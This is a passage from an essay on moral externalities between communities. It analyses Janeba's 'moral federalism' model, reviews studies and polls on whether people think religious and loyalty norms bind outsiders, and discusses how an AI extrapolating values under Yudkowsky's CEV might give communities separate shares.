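|---|---|---|---|
| Each conservative | 0 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Each liberal | 34.5 | 0 | 25.9 |
| Each libertarian | 15 | 0 | 11.25 |
| Average over all 100 people | 11.85 | 18 | 13.39 |

Janeba calls the change from local rules to the mixed system "moral federalism". In the example, it leaves each conservative better off by 22.5. With a narrower majority of 51 conservatives, 39 liberals and 10 libertarians, the gain would rise to 29.25, because each conservative would have more liberals to be distressed about. Janeba considers this consistent with the Bush administration's attempts, after its narrow victory in 2000, to overrule state policies on medical marijuana and assisted suicide. But one administration is very little evidence for a general prediction about narrow majorities.

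### Why living apart does not help the conservatives

A conservative's loss depends on how many liberals there are and what the rules let them do, not on where the conservative lives. If all 30 liberals live in region 2 and it permits the conduct, the loss is 30. If 15 liberals live in each region and both permit it, the loss is still 30.

The ban in region 1 doesn't benefit the conservatives either, because they would abstain without it and no liberals live there. Janeba has to assume separately that conservatives prefer the stricter region when all else is equal, since otherwise they would have no reason to choose it.

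Local rules are therefore no better than defeat for conservatives who would lose a national vote, because they lose γ for every liberal either way. Conservatives who would win the vote give up a complete victory by accepting local rules. In the example, separation benefits only the liberals and libertarians, who escape a national ban.

Local voting does not always separate the groups. Suppose each of two regions has 30 conservatives, 15 liberals and 5 libertarians. Both regions vote for a ban, and no liberal can gain by moving alone because the other region has the same rule. Everyone then has the same loss as under a national ban. Janeba proves that a mixed population of this kind can be stable whenever one side outnumbers the other by more than one person. An AI that assigned each community its own share would prevent this outcome, which would help the liberals but increase each conservative's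 loss by 30.

More regions would not solve the problem. Janeba also considers moderates, who want an intermediate rule and follow it themselves. Suppose there are 40 conservatives, 35 liberals and 25 moderates whose ideal is λ = ½. With two regions, the moderates may live with the liberals, who outvote them and remove all restrictions. Each moderate then loses ½ per liberal, or 17.5 in total. A third region would give the moderates the rule they want, but they can already act as they like where they are, and the liberals' conduct would distress them just as much from across a border.

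### Choosing a system before knowing one's group

Every change in the rules helps one group and hurts another, so the Pareto principle cannot rank the three systems. Janeba compares them from behind a veil of ignorance, an idea he takes from the economist John Harsanyi. People choose a system without knowing whether they will be conservative, liberal or libertarian, but they know how large each group is. They want the lowest expected loss, which is the average of the groups' losses weighted by the chance of belonging to each group.

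With n people in all, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Under local rules with the groups living apart, only conservatives lose. The chance of being one is C/n and the loss is γL, so the expected loss is γCL/n. In the example, this is 0.6 × 30 = 18.
2. Under a national ban, the expected loss is (L/n)[α + β(L − 1)] + (T/n)δL. In the example, this is 0.3 × 34.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 11.85.
3. Both expressions contain the factor L/n. Dividing by it shows that the ban has the lower expected loss when γC > α + β(L − 1) + δT.

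The left side of the condition in step 3 is the total distress that a single liberal's act causes conservatives, which is 60 in the example. The right side is the loss from preventing that act, which is 20 for the liberal, 14.5 for the other liberals and 5 for the libertarians, or 39.5 in total. The ban therefore wins, even though each liberal loses more under it than any conservative does under local rules.

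The national limit never does better than both of the other systems. In the example, its expected loss is a quarter of 18 plus three quarters of 11.85. Janeba's 2004 paper says that adding a limit improves on local rules exactly when a national rule would. In the abstract of the 2006 published version, Janeba says that letting the federal government restrict regional choices is "never optimal". Both statements fit the example, since the limit improves on local rules but a ban does better still.

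Local rules cause the most distress when there are many liberals, who perform the act, and many conservatives, who condemn it, because total distress is proportional to the product of the two numbers. With 80 conservatives, 10 liberals and 10 libertarians, the expected loss under local rules is 8. With 45 conservatives, 45 liberals and 10 libertarians, it is 20.25.

An actual vote involves no such comparison. If γ were 0.01, the 60 conservatives would still vote for a national ban, because any distress is enough to decide their vote. The average loss would still be 11.85 under the ban, but only 0.18 under local rules. Voting and adding up losses are both forms of pooling, but only adding up losses takes account of how much each person minds.

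### Seeing the conduct and knowing about it

In the model so far, a liberal's act distresses conservatives equally in both regions. In an extension, Janeba assumes that nearby acts distress them more than distant ones, because seeing the conduct is worse than merely knowing about it. Conservatives then have a reason to live apart from liberals, and once they do, only the distress from distant acts matters.

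If a distant act hurts half as much, each conservative loses 15 under local rules, and the expected loss falls from 18 to 9. The expected loss under a national ban stays at 11.85, so local rules now have the lower loss. This holds only if a distant act has less than about 0.66 of its original effect, which is 11.85 divided by 18.

The weight of 0.5 could describe several different populations. Every conservative might mind distant acts half as much as nearby ones. Or 30 conservatives might be concerned only about exposure, which distance removes completely, while the other 30 mind an act just as much wherever it happens. The average would be 0.5 and local rules would win in both cases, but in the second, 30 people would still lose 30 each. Their value would be no better satisfied than before, and local rules would win mainly because of how many of their neighbours did not share it.

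### The case for local decisions

The standard economic argument for local government goes back to Wallace Oates's decentralization theorem of 1972. If one region's policy has no spillovers, or effects on people in other regions, local decisions produce greater welfare than a uniform central policy because each region can adapt what its government provides to local tastes and circumstances. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives this as the economic justification for devolution.

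Janeba's model gives the same result as Oates's when γ = 0. Separate rules then hurt nobody, while a national ban would still hurt liberals and libertarians. When γ is above 0, a region's permissive rule creates a spillover, so Oates's condition no longer holds.

Jaume Ventura (2019), in the lecture *Sharing a Government*, describes the traditional approach as a choice between regional governments that ignore the effects of their decisions on other regions and a central government that cannot tailor its policy to each region. Ventura objects that a central government also has the wrong preferences. Most voters in a union live outside the region where a given project would go, so a union parliament pays attention to the project's external effects and neglects its local benefits. The national ban with γ = 0.01 is an extreme case, because the majority responds to a very slight spillover and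 ignores a large loss to the people it restricts.

In *Does Federalism Matter?* (1978), a working paper that became a journal article in 1981, the economist Rose-Ackerman showed that having local governments can change what people want from the national one. Voters may want to extend some states' laws to the whole country, or they may oppose a national law because they benefit from variety. They would have neither motive in a country without separate state laws. Conservatives in Janeba's model want to extend their law because other regions' permissive rules distress them. Liberals benefit from variety when they would lose the national vote.

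In *How Federalism Promotes Unity Through Diversity*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2024) argues that decentralization reduces conflict. People fear a national government in their opponents' hands because it controls so much of their lives. If states and towns decided more, losing a national election would matter less. People who disliked their local laws could "vote with their feet" by moving, and they would choose more carefully than they do in elections, because one vote almost never changes the result. Somin accepts that moving can be expensive, but suggests that giving powers to towns or private institutions would let people change the rules they live under without going far.

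Somin also concedes that many people care about other states' policies for moral reasons, as with abortion, but argues that decentralization can partly mitigate even these conflicts because it removes the chance that one side will impose its preferences on the whole country at once. In Janeba's original model, this assurance is valuable only to liberals and libertarians. A conservative who cares only about whether the conduct happens anywhere loses as much when liberals act freely in one region as when they can do so everywhere. Somin adds that many women can travel out of states that restrict abortion, and cites early data suggesting that such trips may have offset as much as 75% of the decline in abortions there. For someone who objects to abortion wherever it happens, each trip undoes some of what the local law achieved.

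His argument is stronger where people mainly want to control their own surroundings. It also accounts for the danger and expense of fighting over national power, which Janeba's model leaves out. A conservative who expects to lose that fight might reasonably prefer a secure local rule. But the conservatives most likely to win have the strongest reason to break the arrangement. Calabresi and Fish argue in *Federalism and Moral Disagreement* that such compromises are often unstable because one part of a union tries to impose its moral views on the whole. Secession may follow, especially when the central government is weak.

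Gordon and Landa (2020), in *National Conflict in a Federal System*, challenge the claim that federalism lowers conflict, even for ordinary policies. In their model, the national government sets a minimum level of regulation or spending. States can go above it but not below it, so those that want less have a strong reason to fight the national policy. Janeba's national limit is similarly one-sided, because a region may be stricter than the limit but not more permissive. But every state in Gordon and Landa's model benefits when others do more, whereas Janeba's liberals suffer when the other region restricts people like them.

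### Addition, compensation and the size of the losses

The national ban wins in the example because the calculation adds small amounts of distress across many people, so the effect grows with the population. If each group were 100 times larger and γ, α, β and δ stayed the same, one liberal's act would distress 6,000 conservatives. Preventing it would cause a total loss of 2,019.5, of which the liberal's own loss of 20 would be about 1%. The feelings of onlookers on both sides would almost entirely determine the result, and the ban would win whenever a distant act had more than about 0.34 of its original effect, compared with 0.66 in the smaller population. The model includes this distress, but whether it should count at all is a moral question.

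The model also leaves out bargaining between the groups. If its units were money, the conservatives would lose 1,800 in total under local rules, while a ban would cost everyone else 1,185. Each conservative could pay 19.75 to compensate the liberals and libertarians for accepting a ban, and would still be 10.25 better off than under local rules. The conservatives would then get their ban without an override. If distant acts hurt them half as much, they would lose only 900 in total, which is less than the compensation they would have to pay.

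Janeba doubts that governments can handle these conflicts with taxes and payments, as they might other externalities. Taxing conduct that is a fundamental right would be difficult. Compensating those who want a ban would probably be impossible, partly because their perceived losses are so large and partly because a government could not tell who had really suffered them. He concludes that choosing how much to decide locally is probably the best way to handle such conflicts, and perhaps the only one.

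Any real application would also need estimates of γ and the other quantities. American liquor laws are a possible source, because after national Prohibition ended in 1933, many states let localities decide whether to allow alcohol sales. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee (2002), in *Endogenous Policy Decentralization*, studied these laws from 1934 to 1970 and found that states with more varied preferences were more likely to leave the decision to localities. This supports Oates's idea as a description of what governments do. But their model omits "moral externalities", such as a voter's wish to ban sales in every district because drinking is wrong.

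Arnold and Sieg (2023), in *Policy Decentralization in the Post-Prohibition Era*, estimated Texas voters' preferences from legislators' votes and local referendums. They tested for spillovers between districts, meaning whether neighbouring districts' liquor policies changed the policy that voters wanted at home. They found a small effect that they could not distinguish statistically from zero. In the abstract of the revised version, *The Decentralization of Liquor Policies in Texas during the Post-Prohibition Era* (2026), they call the spillovers significant but still predict notable gains from local decisions.

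They recognise that opponents of liquor may suffer just because people drink in another jurisdiction, but their test could easily miss this. A conservative in Janeba's model wants a ban at home whatever the neighbours do. The neighbours' policy would not change which local rule the conservative prefers, so the test would find no spillover, even if each drink in the next county caused great distress.

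## Studies of whom sanctity and loyalty rules are thought to bind

Janeba's model assumes that every conservative minds what liberals do in the other region. How many real believers and patriots resemble those conservatives is an empirical question. Psychologists usually study it by describing someone who breaks a rule, asking participants whether the act was wrong, and then changing one fact, such as the person's religion or country. If a participant no longer thinks the act is wrong, they see the rule as binding only some people, and a partition may be able to satisfy it. A participant who still thinks the act is wrong may have a conduct-anywhere concern. Pollsters ask the related question of whether a religious law should cover people who do not share the religion.

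### Children's judgments about other religions

Much of this research follows the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who from the 1970s studied how people tell moral rules from conventions such as dress codes. One of his tests is whether people think a rule still holds in places that do not have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* stresses that this tradition tries to identify which judgments are moral, not whether they are true. A study can therefore show that a child thinks a rule binds outsiders without showing that it does.

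Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *Gods Word, Religious Rules*, applied the test to religion. They asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children, aged 10 to 16, about four moral rules and seven nonmoral religious ones, and then repeated the study with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, gives the pattern of the questions, with stealing as the example:

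1. Would it be right for religious authorities to remove the rule against stealing?
2. If another religion has no rule about stealing, would it be right for its members to steal?
3. If God or scripture had said nothing about stealing, would it be right for you to steal?
4. If God or scripture had said that you should steal, would it then be right?

On the second question, about outsiders, over 90% of the children thought moral transgressions were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. They did not extend the nonmoral religious rules to outsiders, although they thought that religious authorities could not change some of them. So a child may believe that no religious authority can change a rule and still think it binds only members of the child's own religion. A partition by community suits such rules very well, because they are strict for members but don't apply to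 anyone else.

Nucci also concluded, in a later book, that religious children's morality does not depend on God's word. Kunzman criticises this conclusion, citing Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, who says that the ban on stealing "goes for everybody" because God made it. Sam also thinks stealing would be wrong if God had never mentioned it, so he seems to have two reasons for the same rule. The first reason could in principle make any divine command apply to everyone. But the children also traced the nonmoral rules to God and still exempted outsiders from them, so they did not think divine authorship alone made a rule universal.

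*The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), a dissertation from Yeshiva University, repeated the questions with 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents. Most also thought the typical moral rules applied to everyone.

The clearest figures come from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has a history of violence between Hindus and Muslims. Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018), in *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, interviewed 100 children aged 9 to 15. In their first study, 63 Hindu and Muslim children from a mixed school heard stories in which Hindu and Muslim characters broke two Hindu norms, two Muslim norms and one moral norm. In one story, a Muslim boy named Masood eats beef at a restaurant.

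According to Quartz's *Kids in India might be the future of religious tolerance*, 67% of the children thought it was not okay for a Hindu to break a Hindu norm, but only 9% thought it was not okay for a Hindu to break a Muslim one. Muslim children objected in 89% of cases when a Muslim broke a Muslim norm, while Hindu children objected in 62% of cases when a Hindu broke a Hindu norm. By contrast, UC Santa Cruz's *Children in India exhibit religious tolerance, study finds* (2018) reports that 95% of the children called hitting people wrong whatever the religion of the person who did it, and most thought it would be wrong even if a god allowed it.

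Beef is a demanding example because cows are holy to Hindus. Most of the Hindu children thought that Muslims could eat beef, although Dahl, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Cruz that one might expect them to condemn anyone who kills and eats cows. The second study found the same pattern among 37 Hindu children at a mostly Hindu school, who had far more Hindu friends than Muslim ones. This tolerance therefore did not require close contact with Muslims, but the finding does not show whether contact or information can change a stricter view.

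These results support a partition, but the story about Masood is a mild case because he eats meat that someone else has already prepared. Children who accept his meal might still object to the slaughter of a cow, or to someone leaving a carcass at a temple gate. The story also does not vary whether a Hindu sees him eat. A child who objects might not want to see the meal, or might not want it to happen at all, while a child who says the meal is okay probably has no strong concern of either sort.

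Adults may also differ from children. Dahl says that adult believers often want others to follow their norms. Within the sample, though, older children were more lenient than younger ones, calling 45% of the actions not okay, compared with 56%. A much larger project, the Developing Belief Network, has collected data on children in 16 countries and six religions. According to a summary of its results in *Psychology of Religious Development*, a conference session at the Society for Research in Child Development, children's judgments of religious norms come to depend on the transgressor's religion as they grow older. The network's interviews with parents leave out the most relevant comparison, between violations by members of a religion and the same acts by outsiders. *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior*, the protocol for the first round of data, asks parents only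 about violations committed by members of the religion in question, and then how they would react if their own child did the same.

### Harmless acts and foreign customs

Research with adults has found broader condemnation. In *Culture and Moral Development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) compared Hindus in the temple town of Bhubaneswar with residents of Chicago's Hyde Park district. The researchers asked participants about practices such as a widow eating fish, which many of the Hindus considered a serious wrong, and whether it would be best if everyone in the world followed the rule in question. Many of the Indian participants treated rules about food, dress and ritual as moral obligations rather than conventions.

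But Shweder and his colleagues also recognised context-dependent obligations, which people cannot abolish by agreement but which bind only those in a certain position or society. A Brahman who thinks a widow must never eat fish may believe this follows from what a Brahman widow is, and have no view about widows in Chicago. Someone who hears only that the rule is sacred and unchangeable could easily mistake it for a rule about everyone.

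Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, tested reactions to offensive acts that hurt nobody. They interviewed 360 adults and children, richer and poorer, in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and uses the pieces to clean her bathroom. The researchers asked participants to imagine two foreign countries, one where people often do such a thing and one where they never do, and to say whether both customs were all right or one was bad.

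Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal choice. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, considered them morally wrong. How much an act would bother these participants predicted their condemnation better than whether they thought it was harmful.

The question about two countries comes closer than most to testing for a conduct-anywhere concern, because the act happens far away and the participant will never see it. But it doesn't measure how strongly the participant objects. A participant gives up nothing by calling a foreign custom bad, and might think it wrong for foreigners to eat their dogs without really wanting anyone to stop them. Another might find the thought unbearable and refuse any payment to put up with it. Both would give the interviewer the same answer, but their γ, Janeba's term for the distress that each such act causes,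 would be very different.

Religions also differ in whether their members regard their own rules as moral. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, gave 50 norms to about 50 people in each of five groups: Hindus, Jews, Mormons, Muslims and secular participants. Participants said whether they agreed with each norm and whether that judgment was moral or of some other kind. Secular and Jewish participants classed the same eight norms as moral, all about harm, justice or rights. Mormons added seven of their own religious norms, and Muslims also classed theirs as moral. The Hindus' answers showed no clear division between moral and nonmoral norms.

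Levine and colleagues designed their questions to avoid assuming that a moral rule binds everyone by definition, so the answers do not show that the Mormons and Muslims wanted everyone to follow these rules. The wording of the norms, which came from lists by members of each religion, is more informative. According to one item, many Mormons believe they should write weekly letters to relatives serving as missionaries, which could hardly apply to outsiders. According to another, many Muslims believe "no one should engage in homosexual acts", a rule that is not limited to Muslims. But the researchers did not ask whether participants would apply either rule to people of other religions.

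The reasons people give for their moral judgments offer some indirect evidence of whom they think a rule binds. For *The Moral Reasoning of U.S. Evangelical and Mainline Protestant Children*, Jensen and McKenzie interviewed 120 American Protestant children, adolescents and adults. Evangelical adolescents and adults often appealed to an ethic of divinity, and did so more on public issues than on private ones. Mainline Protestant adults used it for private issues. Evangelicals may therefore be more likely to want divine law to govern society as a whole. But someone can also give a religious reason for leaving others alone, so the type of reason does not establish whom the rule is thought to bind.

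### Rules that follow a person or belong to a place

A partition assigns rules to places, whereas the studies of children mostly attach them to people. *Crossing religious boundaries* (2022) tested both. In its first two studies, adolescents and adults in India and the United States judged people who broke a religious norm in various religious settings. The norm came from the person's own religion, the religion of the setting, or both. Participants often called the act wrong when the norm came from only one of the two.

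Suppose a Hindu temple requires visitors to take off their shoes. If the rule applies because of the setting, a Christian visitor should take off theirs too. A partition handles this kind of rule well, since A can forbid everyone on its territory, including a tourist from B, to make images of its prophet. A rule that follows the person is harder to accommodate. If a member of A makes an image while in B, A's other members may regard this as a violation even if they do not mind images made by B's own citizens. B has no reason of its own to enforce A's rule on the traveller. Because this is a membership concern, addressing it would require an agreement about travellers and emigrants, but not a worldwide ban.

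In a third study, participants considered dilemmas in which a religious norm conflicted with some other concern. They favoured following the norm but accepted that the person had a right to break it. People can therefore believe that someone has an obligation and still leave the decision to them. More religious adults were also more likely to think that people must follow the norms of their own religion, whichever it was. A Hindu who thinks that Muslims ought to keep Muslim rules has a value about outsiders, but a Muslim community would largely fulfil it by governing itself.

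### Condemnation at a distance

Even a person who thinks a rule binds everyone may care less about violations far away. In *Moral Parochialism and Contextual Contingency Across Seven Societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked adults in five small-scale societies and two large ones about harmful acts such as theft and violence. They then asked how bad each act would be if it had happened long ago or far away, or if an important local person had approved of it. Participants tended to condemn the acts less in these cases, and the researchers concluded that condemnation mainly reflects immediate local concerns.

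Piazza and Sousa (2016) disputed this reading in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, arguing that most people who called an act wrong at home still called it wrong elsewhere, even if they judged it less severely. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that they had been comparing two hypotheses, one of which was that such judgments stay constant across contexts if nothing else changes. A drop in severity is evidence against that hypothesis even if people still judge the act wrong.

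The two sides disagree partly about what "parochial" means, and both results matter for a partition. If people still condemn an act at a distance, their value remains unmet when outsiders perform it, though the loss may be smaller if they condemn it less. Janeba's extended model gives distant acts a lower weight for this reason, but we cannot take that weight from Fessler's data, because ratings of wrongness do not measure how much a person loses. The acts in these stories also had victims, so people might respond differently to blasphemy or a forbidden meal.

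Levine and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with 143 Americans and 16 norms on subjects ranging from honour killing to table manners. Participants imagined someone acting against most Americans' attitude to each norm, for example by keeping a lost wallet or carrying out an honour killing. About a third imagined this person in their own community, a third in the place where the norm was common, and a third in some other country. They rated the act on ten measures, including how wrong it was and how much it would bother an observer.

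Moving the act to another country made no detectable difference. Moving it to the place where the norm was common lowered the ratings by an average of 0.34 points, so local custom seems to have excused the act slightly. This result is hard to interpret because the person followed the local custom in some stories, such as the honour killing, and broke it in others, such as keeping the wallet. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the comparison could also have missed a small effect of distance.

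### Loyalty to one's own group and respect from others

A patriot in A may believe that everyone should stand by their own country. This patriot expects B's soldiers to fight for B, might admire them for it, and thinks just as badly of a traitor from B as of one from A. Another patriot believes only that nobody should betray or insult A. A partition suits the first patriot better, because each community can ask its own members for loyalty without demanding anything from the others. The second patriot needs rules about defectors to protect A from betrayal, and would need a rule binding foreigners to protect it from insult.

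The usual measures of loyalty do not distinguish between these two people. *Moral Boundaries* (Enke, 2023) reviews economists' work on moral universalism, the belief that one has the same duties to strangers as to people who are close or similar. In a common test, participants divide $100 between a compatriot and an equally rich foreigner. Researchers also use donations, questions about trust, and questionnaires on values such as loyalty and fairness. People vary a great deal on these measures, and older and more religious people tend to be less universalist.

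The review opens with the head of a German soup kitchen who stopped serving Syrian refugees in 2018 to give priority to Germans, because "these are our people". His reason concerns whom he should help. It does not require foreigners to honour Germany, and he could readily accept that a Syrian charity should put Syrians first. Low universalism is therefore not evidence of a conduct-anywhere concern. It might even make a partition more attractive, since each community would keep its resources for its own members. A nationalist who is furious when foreigners burn the national flag and one who ignores them could divide the $100 in exactly the same way.

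The flag story that Haidt and his colleagues used does not fully separate the two attitudes either. The woman in it is an insider who cuts up her own country's flag. Participants asked about a foreign country where people often do this would probably imagine foreigners cutting up their own flags. Someone who condemns that custom may think that every nation should respect its own symbols. To find out who minds insults from outsiders, an interviewer would also have to ask about foreigners who cut up the participant's flag, first in public and then in a bathroom where none of the participant's compatriots could see it.

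### Surveys on religious law

Polls cover far more people, and their questions are about laws. Between 2008 and 2012, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed over 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries and territories. *The World's Muslims: Religion, Politics and Society* (2013) reports how many wanted sharia, or Islamic law, to be the law of their country. In 21 countries, interviewers asked those who did whether it should also apply to non-Muslims. At least half said yes in only five of the 21. The last column below is the product of the two figures, which estimates the share of all Muslims in each country who held both views.

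| Country | Want sharia as national law | Of these, would apply it to non-Muslims | Share of all Muslims with both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 99% | 61% | 60% |
| Egypt | 74% | 74% | 55% |
| Jordan | 71% | 58% | 41% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 50% | 36% |
| Pakistan | 84% | 34% | 29% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 35% | 62% | 22% |
| Russia | 42% | 22% | 9% |
| Kazakhstan | 10% | 19% | 2% |

Countries differ too much for any general statement about what Muslims want. Large majorities in both Pakistan and Egypt favored sharia, but supporters in Egypt were more than twice as likely as those in Pakistan to want it applied to everyone. A designer who inferred the scope of a community's values from its religion alone would make serious mistakes.

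The question also covers only non-Muslims in the same country. An Egyptian who wants one law for all Egyptians may not want to impose it on Brazil. If so, the rule is about a place, and a partition can satisfy it if non-Muslims can live elsewhere. Sharia also covers many subjects. Someone might want its penalties for theft to apply to everyone but its fasting rules only to Muslims, and a single answer can't record that.

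General questions about tolerance are even less precise. The Pew Research Center (2021) surveyed 29,999 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020 and found that most people in the major religious groups considered respect for all religions very important to being "truly Indian". A Hindu could sincerely agree and still want a national ban on killing cows, perhaps as part of the respect that others owe Hinduism.

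However, people who disapprove of a practice do not always want it forbidden. *Accepting Muslim minority practices* reports experiments in the Netherlands on situations such as a request for a prayer room at work, religious lessons in a community centre and a speech against abortion. Participants felt negatively about these situations on average and thought most of them went against the Dutch way of life, but were still more likely to tolerate than forbid them. The participants lived in the same society as the minority, so distance cannot explain their tolerance.

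### Regional autonomy when people dislike the result

Separate rules are easy to support until another region adopts a rule you oppose. *Ideology and Support for Federalism in Theory—And in Practice*, by Glaser, Berry and Schildkraut, used several American surveys to test whether support lasts in such cases. In 2020, 79% of conservatives and 43% of liberals agreed that the federal government should run only what local governments cannot. The researchers then looked for issues on which this principle conflicted with people's preferred policy.

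California's strict limits on vehicle emissions create one such conflict for conservatives, who tend to dislike environmental regulation. In 2018, 58% of conservatives still thought California should be able to keep its standards if the federal government lowered its own, as did 52% of the conservatives who did not believe in climate change. Support was lower than for the general principle. However, emission standards are not a sanctity issue, and opponents of regulation may mind strict rules elsewhere much less than opponents of blasphemy mind permissive rules elsewhere.

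The Supreme Court has ruled that state and local governments may not require pupils to read the Lord's Prayer or Bible verses in public schools. In surveys from 2000 to 2018, 73% of conservatives who attended services weekly disapproved of this ruling, as did 59% of those who never attended. Among liberals, the figures were 59% and 31%. Glaser and his colleagues take the smaller gap among conservatives as evidence of a real commitment to local control. But local control here would let a state impose a prayer on children of every faith. People might disapprove of the ruling because they want states to be free to decide, or because they want children to pray.

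Abortion comes closest to Janeba's model, because many opponents object to it wherever it happens. In a 2021 poll, interviewers asked people to set aside their own opinion about abortion and say whether the states or the federal government should have more responsibility for abortion law.

| Chose the states | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice | 26% | 40% | 61% |
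| Pro-life | 52% | 54% | 62% |

Conservatives gave almost the same answer whichever side they took on abortion. Liberals and moderates were much more likely to choose the states if they were pro-life. Glaser and colleagues conclude that conservatives support state autonomy more from principle, while liberals tend to support whichever level of government gives them the policy they want. The poll included only 27 pro-life liberals and 72 pro-choice conservatives. Sampling error alone could move the figure for pro-choice conservatives by about 11 points in either direction.

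The poll was taken in 2021, a year before the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which guaranteed a right to abortion throughout the country. Giving the states more responsibility would then have allowed some of them to ban abortion, so pro-life conservatives stood to gain from it. They could have favored state control on principle, or simply as the best result they expected to get. The pollsters did not ask them to choose between state control and a national ban, which is the choice Janeba's conservatives face when they have a majority.

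## Whether reflection would remove the concern with outsiders

Surveys and interviews record what people want now, but under per-community extrapolation an AI would act on what they would want on reflection. If A's members would stop minding what B does after reflecting, the partition would satisfy them, and nobody would need a shared rule or a bargain.

Reflection can also widen a concern. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had settled slavery for every state instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. Few people today would leave that decision to each state. So a designer cannot assume that people who thought longer would care less about what happens elsewhere.

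### How the concern could disappear

Reflection could most simply remove the concern by correcting a false belief. Suppose A's members believe that if anyone anywhere depicts their prophet, God will send a drought on the whole world. They want B to stop depicting him so that the rain will fall. If they are wrong about the cause of droughts, they are like Fred, who asked for the wrong box because he was mistaken about where the diamond was. They could learn that images don't cause droughts and still keep their faith and their own rule against images.

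Some of them might refuse to look at the rainfall records. Yudkowsky discusses a Fred who won't consider that his box might be empty or discuss what should happen if it is, but would still be indignant to find it empty. Yudkowsky calls such a wish muddled, and in his proposal a muddled objection has less power to block what other people want.

A concern can also shrink with reflection if it is only a means to something else. Yudkowsky gives the comic example of a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would prefer a plan with three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. Similarly, a mother in A might want a worldwide ban on the images because she fears that her children will see them and lose their faith. She may be right about the danger, but with more thought she might prefer a filter at the border and a say in her children's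 schooling. She would give up nothing she values, and she would no longer need B to stop.

Hostility is different, because reflection removes it only if the person disowns it. Arbital's campaigner against green shoes disowns it after seeing a printout of their own bitterness. In Yudkowsky's original essay, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of what Fred wants on reflection.

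This works only because Fred already disapproves of his motive. A campaigner who thought people in green shoes deserved bitterness could read the printout and carry on campaigning. Yudkowsky's procedure would check whether Fred wants a desire included before acting on it. A believer who regards anger at blasphemers as a virtue would want that anger included.

### The case for survival

Thomas Cederborg, whose criticism of one bargaining rule Yudkowsky accepted in a 2023 note on Arbital, argues that punishing heretics can be a moral norm that people sincerely hold. He was commenting on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, a post in which Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, suggests that well-meaning people often cause harm because they also want status, which leads them to play down risks. Cederborg replies that some people cause horrors by achieving exactly what they think is right.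 He says that people in many cultures have heard stories in which "heretics deserve eternal torture in hell" and felt that this is how the world should work.

Cederborg's evidence is that people wrote long meditations in private diaries about whether they themselves deserved hell. They wondered who counted as a heretic but took for granted that heretics deserved hell. He admits that this evidence is uncertain, because a diarist might have expected someone to read the diary, or might have been practising remorse to show it convincingly to others. He also accepts that any reasonable extrapolation of such a person might produce someone who finds hell abhorrent. Dai thinks there is a big chance that these apparent values are errors that grew out of status games, but he would not want to rely on that.

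The diaries are better evidence that the diarists were sincere than that their convictions would survive reflection, since a sincere conviction can depend on a false belief. They do suggest that hostility isn't the whole explanation, because people who fear that they deserve hell themselves are not merely rationalizing a dislike of outsiders. But someone who thinks heretics deserve hell may be content to leave the punishment to God, and would then want nothing from an AI.

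Cederborg also describes an imaginary believer, Gregg, whose concern grows stronger during extrapolation. Gregg's deepest wish is to become morally pure. His religion forbids him to compromise about what the world should look like or to negotiate with heretics, and he does not yet live up to these rules. If an AI modelled him as more the person he wished he were, the modelled Gregg would be stricter. Yudkowsky relies on Fred's wish to be a better person to remove his hatred, but the same wish would make Gregg lose his remaining tolerance. Cederborg shows only that a population of billions probably includes many kinds of mind that nobody has considered, not that people like Gregg exist.

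A milder believer is harder to dismiss as a fanatic. Suppose a woman in A thinks God forbade all mankind, not just A, to make images of the prophet. She expects no drought, has no children to protect and bears B no ill will. She may even want B to stop for B's own good. Correcting a mistake about consequences, finding another way to protect a child or exposing a hidden grudge would not change her wish that B stop. If she learned that God had given no such command, she would lose that wish, along with her reason for following the rule herself. But as long as she believes God gave the command to everyone, she has the same reason to want B to obey it as she has to obey it herself.

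She might still change her mind about whom the command addresses. The children in Nucci and Turiel's study exempted outsiders from rules they traced to God. But studying the command further could also persuade someone who exempts outsiders that it binds everyone.

Reflection would probably affect members of the same community differently. If it removed the concern from half of A's members, A's average loss would fall, but the other half would lose as much as before, as with Janeba's conservatives.

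### Reflecting apart or together

The outcome may also depend on whom A's members talk to while the AI extrapolates their values. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to model people who had "grown up farther together", rather than alone in a padded cell, partly so that it would include the social forces that help make people nicer.

An AI could carry out the steps in either order:

1. It could divide the world first, extrapolate A's members in the company of other members of A, and apply the result to A's share.
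2. It could extrapolate everyone together first, and divide the world afterwards if people still wanted separate shares.

In the first order, A's members could learn every fact about B's images without getting to know anyone who paints them. In the second, some of them might befriend a painter and decide that the images are her own business. Or she might stop painting the prophet once she understood what the images meant to her friends, in which case A's members would keep their concern but she would no longer be acting against it.

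An AI could model community A's members as people who had spent years among outsiders and still apply the result only in A, so giving communities separate shares does not require them to reflect in isolation.

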